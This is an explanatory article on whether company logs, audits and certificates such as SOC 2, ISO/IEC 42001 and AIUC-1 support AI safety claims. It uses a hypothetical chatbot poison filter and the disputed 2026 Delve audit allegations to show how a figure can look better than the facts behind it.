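# Company compliance records as evidence for AI safety claims

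## From internal record to public safety claim

Companies that run software keep records of what it does, such as server logs, labels that moderators attach to posts, tickets that engineers close, and messages flagged by a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). Such records about a company's own controls are its compliance metadata. Engineers use them every day to find faults, and companies also use them in public to support safety claims, which are statements that a product is safe or that a safeguard exists and works. AI companies make many such claims, for example about filters against dangerous requests or tests that a model passed before release. People outside the company can seldom examine the systems themselves, so figures from the company's records are often their only evidence.

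Since long before AI, manufacturers, banks and mining companies have used their own records to support statements about safety, security and pollution, and accountants and certifiers have been paid to check those records. Economists have studied when a buyer should believe a seller who chooses what to disclose. Both the practice and the research bear on whether a record that a company made itself can support what the company tells the public.

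### One filter in June

A hypothetical company has a chatbot and a filter that should stop users from getting help with poisons. In June, users send ten million messages, of which 2,000 are real requests for such help. The public cares about those 2,000 requests, but nobody knows how many there are.

The filter scores every message for danger. When a score passes a set threshold, the filter logs the time, the score and the action that followed. In June it writes 1,500 entries, 1,200 for real poison requests and 300 for harmless messages, such as chemistry homework. Another 800 poison requests score below the threshold, so the filter doesn't log them. The log's coverage, meaning the share of all real cases that it captures, is therefore 60%. Nobody can calculate this from the log alone, because it omits the missed requests. An engineer could estimate the misses by reading a random sample of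 the messages that the filter let pass. But only about one in 12,500 of those is a poison request, so a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain one or none.

Human reviewers then read the 1,500 flagged messages and label each one as dangerous or harmless. Even if they make no mistakes, their labels depend on a written policy. If the company decides in July that questions about historical poisonings no longer count as dangerous, the July figure will drop even though users are asking for the same things as before. The labels also leave out detail, since an idle question and a worked-out plan are both labeled "dangerous".

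An analyst adds up the labels and finds 1,200 dangerous requests. The filter blocked 1,188 of them, but in the other twelve cases the block came too late and the user got an answer. The analyst has to make decisions even to get these totals. One user who rephrases the same request forty times could count as one case or forty, and an hour when the log was down could be counted as an hour without incidents.

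The analyst then divides 1,188 by 1,200 and gets 99%. Dividing the same 1,188 blocks by the 2,000 requests that users actually sent gives 59%. Both calculations are correct, but the analyst uses 1,200 because the database has no other denominator. The "proactive rate" that social media platforms publish is similar, since its denominator is the posts the platform acted on.

Management now puts the figure into an assertion, a written statement that something meets stated criteria: "In June the filter blocked at least 98% of the poison requests that our reviewers confirmed." The statement is carefully worded and true. An accounting firm draws sixty entries from the log, checks the labels against the policy, confirms that the blocks took place and recalculates the rate. It then gives the opinion that management's statement is fair, which is also true. But because the firm started from the log,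 it could not have found the 800 missing requests.

The final version, on the company's website, reads "Independently verified: our safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests." It no longer mentions June or uses the word "confirmed", and it refers to dangerous requests in general instead of poison requests, and to "our safeguards" instead of one filter. Most of the gap between 59% and 99% arose much earlier than this marketing claim, when the filter didn't log the requests it missed and the analyst used the only denominator available. Nobody lied at either of those steps, and an assessor who examined only the later ones would find very little wrong.

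### How far a record should move a reader

Tracing a figure back through these steps shows where it came from. It doesn't yet show how much weight the figure deserves. For that, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a change of belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

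Suppose a reader thinks it 70% likely that the filter works, where "works" means that it stops at least nine in ten poison requests. The company shows the reader a dashboard with a green light. The light is green with probability 0.98 if the filter works and 0.95 if it doesn't, because it only indicates that the program is running and answering in time, which a bad filter does almost as reliably as a good one. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. The reader's new probability is

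(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.686 / 0.971 ≈ 70.6%

So the green light has changed the reader's confidence that the filter works by about half a percentage point. Suppose an outside team writes its own poison requests, sends them to the chatbot and counts how many get through. A working filter passes this test with probability 0.9, and a faulty one with probability 0.2. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the reader's confidence from 70% to about 91%.

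Evidence with a ratio near 1 is uninformative because it would look much the same whether or not the claim were true. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) called evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 neutral news, since it leaves every prior belief unchanged. He also proved that one piece of evidence is more favourable than another, whatever the reader's prior, exactly when its likelihood ratios are higher. This result helps when a company and its critics start with very different beliefs. A sceptic who gives the filter a 20% chance would move to 20.5% after the green light and to 53% after the test. The sceptic and the optimist therefore have no reason to disagree about which evidence is better, even though they still disagree about the filter.

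The dashboard is useful because it can show a red light. A red light has probability 0.02 if the filter works and 0.05 if it doesn't, so it would lower the same reader's confidence that the filter works from 70% to 48%. Engineers want the dashboard on the wall so they can watch for red, but a press release can only report green.

In practice, nobody knows such probabilities to two decimal places, but a company can sometimes test whether its dashboard would show that a filter is bad. It can install a filter it knows to be bad on a test system and check whether the dashboard changes.

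Evidence can also fail by being circular, meaning that a reader can trust it only if the claim it supports is already true. For example, the company might replace its human reviewers with a second copy of the filter, let the copy label the messages, and report that its labels match the filter's decisions in 99.9% of cases. The match supports the filter's accuracy only if the copy is accurate, which is in question because the copy is the same filter. Similarly, the company might claim that no employee has altered the log because the log contains no entry for an alteration, even though anyone able to alter the log could also delete the entry.

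The green light correctly shows that the program was running, but not how well the filter catches poison requests. This makes it uninformative about the filter's performance, but not circular, since a reader can believe it without assuming anything about that performance. An outside monitoring firm could even confirm it minute by minute. Circular evidence needs a second source whose reliability does not depend on the claim. The green light needs a different remedy, because a second source, an auditor's signature or a cryptographic seal on the log would still only confirm that the program was running. The company has to measure something else to support a claim about how well the filter works.

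### Five tests and one published pass

The increase to 91% assumed that the company had commissioned only one test. Suppose instead that it commissioned five, from teams working independently of one another, then published one pass and withheld the other four results. A filter that works is almost certain to pass at least one of the five tests. But a filter that doesn't work has only a 0.8⁵, or 0.33, probability of failing all five, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least one. The likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to about 1.5, and the reader should be about 78% confident that the filter works.

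That figure assumes the company publishes only one pass, however many it has. If the company were known to publish every pass, one published pass would mean four failures, a result that is very unlikely for a filter that works (probability 0.00045) and fairly common for one that doesn't (0.41). The reader should then be nearly sure that the filter is bad, even though the published document is genuine and identical in all of these cases.

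| What the reader believes about one published pass | Probability that the filter works (70% before) |
|---|---|
| The company ran one test | 91% |
| It ran either one test or five, equally likely, and publishes one pass if it has any | 84% |
| It ran five tests and publishes one pass if it has any | 78% |
| It ran five tests and publishes every pass | under 0.3% |

Two papers from 1981 argue for assuming the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie, because anyone can open the box later and count. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven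 and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to print the true number, so an effective ban on lying is enough and no disclosure law is needed.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavorable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

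The argument depends heavily on verification. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A patient can't check this, mainly because nobody has defined "best". Buyers should treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. "We develop AI responsibly" is the same type of claim. For sellers who can't describe quality in a checkable way, Grossman's alternative was a warranty against something everyone can observe afterwards, such as a car breaking down.

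Milgrom himself pointed out a second, stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Checking that a test report is genuine does not show that the salesman has no others. Milgrom relaxed one part of the model by letting the buyer take in only a limited number of results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result shown. The 78% in the table comes from this kind of reasoning, applied to a reader who can take in only one result and knows that it is the best of five.

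In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information at all. If a firm with bad news stays silent, investors can't tell it apart from firms that have nothing to report.

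In the filter example, suppose the company publishes nothing. If the reader is certain that the company ran one outside test, silence means a failure, and the reader's confidence should fall from 70% to 23%. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the company ran a test, it should fall to 59%, and if the chance is one in ten, to 68%. A company that fails a test no outsider has heard of therefore loses almost no credibility by staying silent. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* later found that as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information, the firm discloses news it would otherwise have withheld. A public list of the tests a company has commissioned, drawn up before the results arrive, should therefore do some good even if it contains no results.

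All of this assumes that readers reason well. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders predicted this accurately on average. Someone who reads one safety page about one chatbot gets no such feedback, so the penalty for silence is probably smaller than the theory suggests.

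Pressure to publish can also lead a company to avoid bad news by not looking for it. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reports a warning by the software trade group BSA that requiring companies to publish internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. BSA has an obvious interest in the matter, but the incentive it describes is real.

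### What an outside assessor adds

One way to deal with unpublished reports is to bring in someone who is allowed to read them. Accountants in many countries do such work under one international standard, ISAE 3000. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national printing of that standard, an assurance engagement has three parties. The responsible party, here the company, answers for what is being examined, here its filter. The practitioner examines it and writes a report. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to rely on that report. ICAEW's *Three-party relationship*, a guide from the accountancy institute for England and Wales, lists this arrangement as one of the five elements that any assurance engagement must have. A legislature or the users themselves can hire the practitioner, but so can the company's own management.

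The practitioner measures against benchmarks called criteria, and the result depends a good deal on who chooses them. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction. One company might measure it by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of customers who bought again within three months. These two measures could give quite different results for the same company. Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria that are unsuitable for a light examination are also unsuitable for a thorough one, so more testing cannot make up for unsuitable criteria.

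Under the standard, a misstatement is a difference between what management reported and what a correct measurement under the criteria would have given. If the criterion is "share of confirmed requests blocked", then 99% is correct, and the omission of the 800 lost poison requests is not a misstatement. A practitioner who takes completeness seriously should object to that criterion before starting work, because one who accepts it can do everything else properly and still miss the problem.

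Practitioners offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states positively that "in our opinion" the company complied. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company did not comply. The work may consist largely of questioning the company's staff and comparing totals, with fewer items examined and little or no testing of controls. The amount of work varies widely. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, limited assurance must raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", but it can fall anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so the report must summarize what the practitioner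 did. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, since practitioners test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

The likelihood ratio applies to these opinions as it does to dashboards. A reader should ask how often the practitioner would have reached the same conclusion if the claim had been false. If the opinion rests on a few interviews with staff, that may be nearly always.

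In accounting, an attestation is an independent practitioner's report on whether an assertion, or the subject matter behind it, meets stated criteria. The company does the measuring and the practitioner checks it. SOC 2 reports, which cover software companies' security controls, are a familiar example and have their own evidence rules. The attestation standard also allows direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. The accounting firm with the sixty log entries was doing an attestation. The outside team that wrote its own poison requests was doing something much closer to a direct engagement, and it didn't need the log for its test.

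Certification is a narrower term than attestation. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses "attestation" for any statement, issued after a decision, that an object fulfils specified requirements. A company can attest to its own product, which the glossary calls a declaration, and an outside consultant working under the company's control still counts as the company. Certification is attestation by an independent third party that is also not a user of the product. Accreditation concerns the competence and impartiality of the certifying body.

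A certificate gives readers a simple yes, which the certifier can keep valid through repeated checks and can suspend or withdraw. An accountant's attestation is a report with a described scope, a stated level of assurance and sometimes reservations, usually about a period that has ended, so readers have to read it to understand the result. The phrase "independently verified" on the chatbot company's website makes the attestation look like a certificate. ISAE 3000 partly addresses this by requiring a practitioner who allows a symbol or badge to make the written report readily available with it, for example through a link.

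NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) sets a modest minimum for AI audits, which should be able to validate a developer's claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls around it. The agency also notes the risk of "audit-washing," a term Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent what a system does.

### Checking the controls in place of the results

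The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society*, took this worry much further. Audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental policy, and Power traced the spread to political demands for accountability. Auditors can't easily observe whether a school teaches well or a hospital heals, but they can check whether the organisation has a system for managing quality and whether that system leaves documents behind. So audits come to check systems of control instead of results. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable, and they shift effort towards whatever auditors can see. *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, a London School of Economics summary of Power's research, gives the example of value-for-money audits in government. These were supposed to focus attention on outcomes and on whether policies worked, but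 in practice they focused it on measurable outputs and costs. Power also argued that risk management dwelt on the risks that are easy to audit and neglected the complicated ones.

An audit of the poison filter could go wrong in this way. The auditor would find a log, a labelling policy, trained reviewers and a manager's signature under every monthly report, all in order, even though the filter was letting through two in five poison requests.

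Still, checking results is not always better, because some safeguards exist to prevent disasters that are rare even without them. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in a given year without the safeguard and no chance with it, then a year without one has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, which is weaker evidence than the green light. An auditor will then learn more by examining how the safeguard works than by counting disasters. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, also takes a milder line than the book, allowing that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may add to it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents the 2019 model of how organisations produce audit trails as an answer to the book's critics.

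There is some direct evidence that a process standard can go with better results. OHSAS 18001, a certificate for workplace safety management, required companies to have certain procedures but set no target for injuries, which makes it a nearly pure case of Power's problem. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury figures for individual American workplaces. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. The paper then compared the change over time at certified workplaces with the change at similar uncertified ones, and estimated that certification itself cut injury and illness cases by 20%.

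That is a serious reply to Power, at least for factories and warehouses in one country. In Spain, the link between the same certificate and accident rates looks much weaker. The American researchers could settle the matter only because they had injury figures from outside the certification process. These figures are close to independent outcome data, meaning results recorded by someone the company does not control, but the Bureau's survey still relies on injury logs that employers fill in themselves.

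## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A hospital considering the chatbot will probably ask for the company's SOC 2 report before asking about poisons. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report is an attestation on the controls that protect a software company's systems and its customers' data. Only a certified public accountant (CPA) firm can issue one, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many large American customers won't sign a contract without one. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports and mention them on their security web pages.

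A SOC 2 examination is an established procedure for turning a company's own records into a report that outsiders can rely on. In March 2026, an anonymous author alleged that Delve, a software vendor, had reduced the examination to copying and pasting for hundreds of companies.

### How the examination works

The company first describes its system: what the product does, which servers and software it runs on, who operates it, what data it holds and what the company has promised its customers. The AICPA calls these promises service commitments. For instance, the chatbot company might promise to keep the hospital's conversations confidential.

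The AICPA's trust services criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In practice every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add any of the others. The criteria are broad, and the company writes its own controls to meet them. For example, one criterion requires a company to remove people's access once they are no longer entitled to it, and the company's control might be "IT staff close a leaver's accounts within one business day." Management then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria.

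A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Suppose one control requires the company to close the accounts of people who leave, and 84 people left during a six-month period. To test the control, the auditor draws a random sample of 25 from this population of 84 and compares each person's leaving date in the personnel system with the account closure time in the access log.

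If eight of the 84 people who left kept their access too long, a sample of 25 will miss all eight about 5% of the time. If there were four such cases, it will miss them all about 24% of the time, and if there was only one, 70% of the time. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence that the failure wasn't widespread, but poor evidence that it never happened, and a thief may need only one former employee's password.

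Some controls go untested. For example, if nobody reported a security incident during the six months the audit covers, the auditor can't check how the company handles incidents and writes that the control's effectiveness could not be tested.

In the opinion at the front of a Type II report, the auditor concludes whether the company's description of its system is fair, whether the controls were suitably designed, and whether they "operated effectively throughout the period". The auditor usually also states the purpose of the controls, which is "to provide reasonable assurance" that the company achieved its "service commitments and system requirements". One late account closure will appear as an exception in the table of results, but it doesn't necessarily change the opinion. If the exceptions are serious enough that the company missed a criterion, the auditor qualifies the opinion or gives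 an adverse one. A customer who sees only a "SOC 2" badge on a website can't tell which opinion the auditor gave or what exceptions the auditor found.

The auditor's opinion in a SOC 2 report covers commitments that the company itself has made. If a chatbot company promises confidentiality and 99.9% uptime in its contracts but nothing about dangerous requests, the opinion doesn't cover dangerous requests. The company can also leave a supplier's controls out of the examination, in which case the auditor assumes that those controls work. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can leave out that developer's controls in this way.

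### When the client's own record is the evidence

In the test of leavers, the company supplied the list, the dates and the log. The AICPA's attestation standards allow this under certain conditions. AT-C 105, which covers all attestation work, requires the practitioner to be independent, to use suitable criteria that readers can consult, and to stay sceptical throughout. AT-C 205, which covers examinations (engagements that give reasonable assurance), requires a practitioner who uses the company's information to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose. Where necessary, this includes getting evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and judging whether it is precise and detailed enough.

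The list of leavers is accurate if the 84 people left on the dates given, and complete if nobody is missing. An engineer might have exported the list with a query that skips contractors, so the auditor can watch the engineer run the query, read its conditions and compare the total with payroll. How precise the evidence must be depends on the control. A log that records only dates can show that an account closed within a day but not within an hour.

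Under the international standard, ISAE 3000, practitioners should consider the relevance and reliability of their evidence. Its guidance generally treats outside sources as more reliable than internal ones, and the practitioner's direct observations as more reliable than inferences. It treats internal records as more reliable when the controls over them work.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its evidence standard, AS 1105, governs financial audits, not SOC 2 work. Under AS 1105, an auditor who relies on company-produced information must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them, and must also evaluate its precision and detail. The words "as necessary" in AT-C 205 leave more to the auditor's judgement. But testing controls can be circular. If the administrators who could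 alter an access log also run the controls that protect it, clean results from those controls add little, and comparing the log with payroll would give stronger evidence.

In 2024 the PCAOB also set requirements for information that a company receives from outside, such as bank records, and then passes to its auditor electronically. The auditor must understand how the company obtained and handled the information, and must either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that guard against changes. The same precaution would make sense when an AI company commissions outside tests of its model and gives an assessor its own copy of the results.

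### A complete log of the wrong events

The poison filter's log for June would pass all of these tests. Its 1,500 entries are accurate because each one matches a message that the filter flagged, complete because a separate counter in the software also shows 1,500 flags, and precise to the millisecond. But the log omits the 800 poison requests that scored below the threshold, and these standards don't require auditors to look for them.

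Completeness is relative to a population, and in a test of controls, the wording of the control determines the population. If the control reads "the filter blocks every message that scores above the threshold", the population is the messages that scored above the threshold. An auditor could object to this wording only if the control was supposed to meet some criterion about harmful answers, and the trust services criteria contain none. The auditor can hardly object to the criteria themselves, because the AICPA set them for SOC 2 work and they suit the question of whether customers can trust the company with their data.

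Testing before release has a similar difficulty. Suppose the company's control requires the safety team to sign an evaluation before any model goes live. The company released eleven models during the period, and the auditor finds a signature for each, dated before the release. This supports the claim that the company evaluates its models before releasing them. But a company with an easy evaluation would have the same signatures, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the models are safe.

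A SOC 2 examination can be more useful for judging whether the logs have been altered. An auditor can examine who has permission to delete entries, whether the system sends copies to a store that those people can't reach, and whether someone reviews the permissions. This evidence comes from outside the log, so it avoids the circularity of trusting a log because it records no alterations. It gives a reader some reason to believe that the entries are the ones the filter originally wrote, though it doesn't reveal poison requests that the filter missed. Similar checks are relevant to whether a thief could copy a model.

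### What the anonymous author alleged

Many young companies find the examination slow and buy software to get through it. A compliance platform collects settings and screenshots from the client's systems, supplies draft policies and often introduces an auditor. Two university dropouts founded Delve, one of these platforms, in 2023. It went through the startup programme Y Combinator, raised $32 million in July 2025 and advertised that AI could make a client compliant in days. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* put Delve's valuation at $300 million.

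In December 2025 someone sent several hundred of Delve's clients an unsigned email saying that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been publicly accessible, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive told clients that the allegations were false and their reports valid. On 18 March 2026 a writer who claims to work for one of those clients published an analysis of the leaked files. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company's platform wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real testing. The table compares the normal division of labour with the one alleged in *Delve*.

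| Part of the report | Who normally writes it | How it came about at Delve, according to DeepDelver |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The auditor | Delve's template already contained it |
| Management's assertion | The company, usually from the auditor's template | The client signed a ready-made letter |
| System description | The company | Stock text, to which the client added a few paragraphs, a network diagram and a staff chart |
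| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls, and the auditor writes the tests and results | Stock text for all three |

The figure that drew most attention came from a text search of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak. DeepDelver found one stock sentence, about a security tool that scans devices automatically, in 493 of them. A sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. These counts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because sharing a sentence doesn't make two reports nearly identical. The leak also included unfinished drafts and test documents, so the 494 files don't represent 494 audited companies. Shared wording in the system description is to be expected from any platform that gives its clients a template.

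The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and according to DeepDelver all 259 had the same conclusions on four controls that the auditor supposedly couldn't test. According to the reports, no client had suffered a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or roles, or lost a customer. The fourth control concerned insurance against cyberattacks. An auditor can check whether a policy exists even if no attack has happened, but the conclusion beside this control was about incidents and was missing a word.

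A rough calculation shows how odd the customer result is. If each client had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its examination period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 590,000. Even at 99% each, it would be only 7%. The result would be less surprising if the 259 included duplicates, test files, or very young clients with hardly any customers to lose, but none of these would explain the insurance conclusion.

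Some drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's opinion before the client had filled in the blank spaces for its company description and signature. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes a related allegation that conclusions existed before observation periods had ended and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

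According to DeepDelver, the platform also offered clients ready-made board minutes, ten default risks for the risk assessment and three simulated security incidents, all of which they could accept with a click. When the author's employer had not enrolled some existing staff in time, the platform allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete anyway.

The most public product was the trust page, where a company lists its security measures for customers. The author says that a full page was available at first login, before the company had done any work, and that the list was the same at the end. It included a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired specialists) and data recovery exercises, neither of which had happened, according to the author.

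If these allegations are true, the resulting reports are useless as evidence of a client's security. An opinion written into a template before anyone examines the client would be the same for a careful company and a careless one, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. This doesn't mean the clients were insecure, and some may have had excellent security.

### Delve's answer

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies the allegations and says that it does not issue compliance reports. According to the company, its software collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network of accredited firms, which other platforms also use. Delve argues that overlapping text is normal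 because many clients adopt the same standard controls and the auditors supply the templates. It says the board minutes and policies were only starting points that customers had to review and change.

This argument is partly persuasive, because two small software companies on the same cloud service may well need the same controls and might describe them in the same words. But it covers only the left half of the controls table, where the company lists what it does, and not the right half, where the auditor records test results. Delve also says the draft report came before the auditor's testing. The two sides therefore agree that drafts came early, but they dispute what the drafts contained and whether auditors did anything afterwards that could have changed them.

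DeepDelver tried to answer this by comparing drafts with final reports. In the two companies' comparisons shown in the post, DeepDelver found no differences in wording apart from the auditor's digital signature, and claims the same for the rest. The wording would match if nobody had tested anything, but also if an auditor had tested everything and found no faults, though the insurance conclusion should have stood out to anyone who read it. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence than the reports, because they should show who tested each item and on what day.

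Besides denying the allegations, Delve soon announced free repeat audits by AICPA-accredited auditors, free penetration tests and clearer labels on its templates. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the chief executive apologized to customers and admitted that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". According to the statement, Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had halted any automation that touched audit workflows. The chief executive also alleged that the supposed whistleblower was an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign.

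The accusation of theft, even if correct, doesn't help Delve much on the main question. By saying that an attacker took its audit-tracking spreadsheet, the company confirmed that the spreadsheet was real. Its December email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces, had already described the linked files as draft audit reports. Delve also says that the attacker quoted selectively, which is possible. By removing audit firms, Delve admitted that some of them were not good enough, but not that any report was false.

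The repeat audits could provide better evidence than either side's statements. If new auditors found that controls described in the first reports had never existed, that would undermine Delve's account. Clean results would be more ambiguous, since clients have had time and a strong reason to fix any problems since March.

Business partners acted before such results were available. *The Delve Scandal* names three clients that announced a move to rival platforms. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a university's copy of a TechCrunch story, reports that Y Combinator removed Delve from its public portfolio and that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split. The investor Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment, then restored the main one. These private decisions about reputation are not official findings on whether the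 allegations are true.

### The AICPA's response

The AICPA had started to worry about fast, cheap SOC work before DeepDelver's post. *Attestation*, an index page of the institute's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, lists a February 2026 article in which CPAs warn that the push for volume may reduce quality and objectivity. It also lists an April article on the ethics of working with companies that sell SOC software, including referrals, advertising and conflicts of interest.

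The AICPA took the more practical step in May through peer review, in which one CPA firm inspects a selection of another's work, normally every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains the new guidance without mentioning Delve. Reviewers should find out which outside platforms a firm uses, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If they see warning signs, they should select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier years, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

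A reviewer who reads only one report can easily miss copying, because a copied report may look professional on its own. Comparing five reports gives a much better chance of catching it. If half of a firm's many reports are copies of the same template, a random five will include at least two copies 81% of the time. The chance falls to 47% if three in ten are copies and to 8% if one in ten are, so this method will probably miss a firm that copies only occasionally.

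As Delve's point about standard controls implies, similar controls at similar companies prove little. But the choice of risks, sample sizes and procedures should reflect the auditor's judgement, and a thoughtful auditor would be unlikely to make the same choices for a hospital supplier and a dating app.

If the work was not done properly, the peer reviewer will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming". The firm is then more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review report, and it may have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to check its completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients and contact the reviewers early. The institute also has specialists re-examine some reviewers' conclusions. These measures apply to the CPA firm but not to the software vendor, which is outside the peer review system. A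 customer who relied on a bad report may never hear about the problem.

The AICPA is also rewriting the underlying attestation standards, for reasons that go well beyond SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes plans to fix parts of the rules that practitioners find difficult and to add standards for sustainability information. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published the main draft on 26 February 2026, and a companion draft with matching changes to other sections followed in March.

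The drafts would bring AT-C 205's evidence requirements closer to the rules for financial audits. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), practitioners would face new requirements for using the work of a specialist hired by management and information on which someone else has already reported. They would also have to assess the risk of misstatement, including fraud, more thoroughly. The duty to get evidence about accuracy and completeness applies to examinations but is absent from the draft for reviews, which give only limited assurance. A review of a company's safety figures could therefore rely on a log that nobody had checked for missing entries.

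For many subjects, the draft asks practitioners to consider risks to characteristics such as completeness and accuracy. When the subject is how well controls operate, they would instead assess risk by reference to the control's objective. This could matter for AI, because an auditor who took it seriously might ask what a safety filter is for before counting its log entries. But the objective would still come from the company and the criteria, so a filter whose stated objective is to block high-scoring messages would fare no worse under the draft than it did before.

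Comments on both drafts closed on 30 June 2026, the date of a letter from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026). The AICPA expected to adopt the changes in 2027, after revisions. According to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* (2026), the changes would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, with earlier use allowed. Until then, the current AT-C 205 applies, and it already forbids most of what DeepDelver alleges. A separate proposal, open for comment until mid-January 2027, would update the framework that CPAs use to evaluate controls over information systems. That description fits the trust services criteria, though the magazine's index doesn't name them.

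### Certificates written for AI

Because SOC 2 barely addresses what a model does, AI companies have also turned to AI-specific certificates. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The company must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, set objectives, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs, testing and incident reporting. A company can leave out controls if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability.

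A certifier first reads the company's documents, then checks for evidence that staff follow them. It returns every year for a smaller audit and every three years for a full one. The standard sets no pass mark for models. The certifier may ask whether the company has defined how it tests models and kept the results, but a company can choose an easy test, run it as defined and still conform.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 under the headline "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". Two months earlier, Amazon had announced its own for four named cloud services, including Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Amazon's wording is easier to check because every certificate has a scope, and Amazon lists the services within it. The certifier examined how Anthropic manages its AI, but "for responsible AI" suggests a judgement on the AI itself.

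The certificate does support the narrower claim that an outside body found a working system for managing AI risks within a stated scope. Certification could make products safer over time, as the safety certificate that Viswanathan and colleagues studied did for American workplaces. But there is little data on harm from AI products comparable to the injury data they used, so for now readers can only guess how much the certificate improves safety.

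AIUC-1 is closer to a test of the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. These agents are AI systems that act for a business, for example by answering its customers and issuing refunds. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An auditor checks the company's policies and safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or invent facts. To keep the certificate, the company must undergo new tests at least every quarter. The voice company ElevenLabs has advertised its AIUC-1 certificate together with insurance for its agents.

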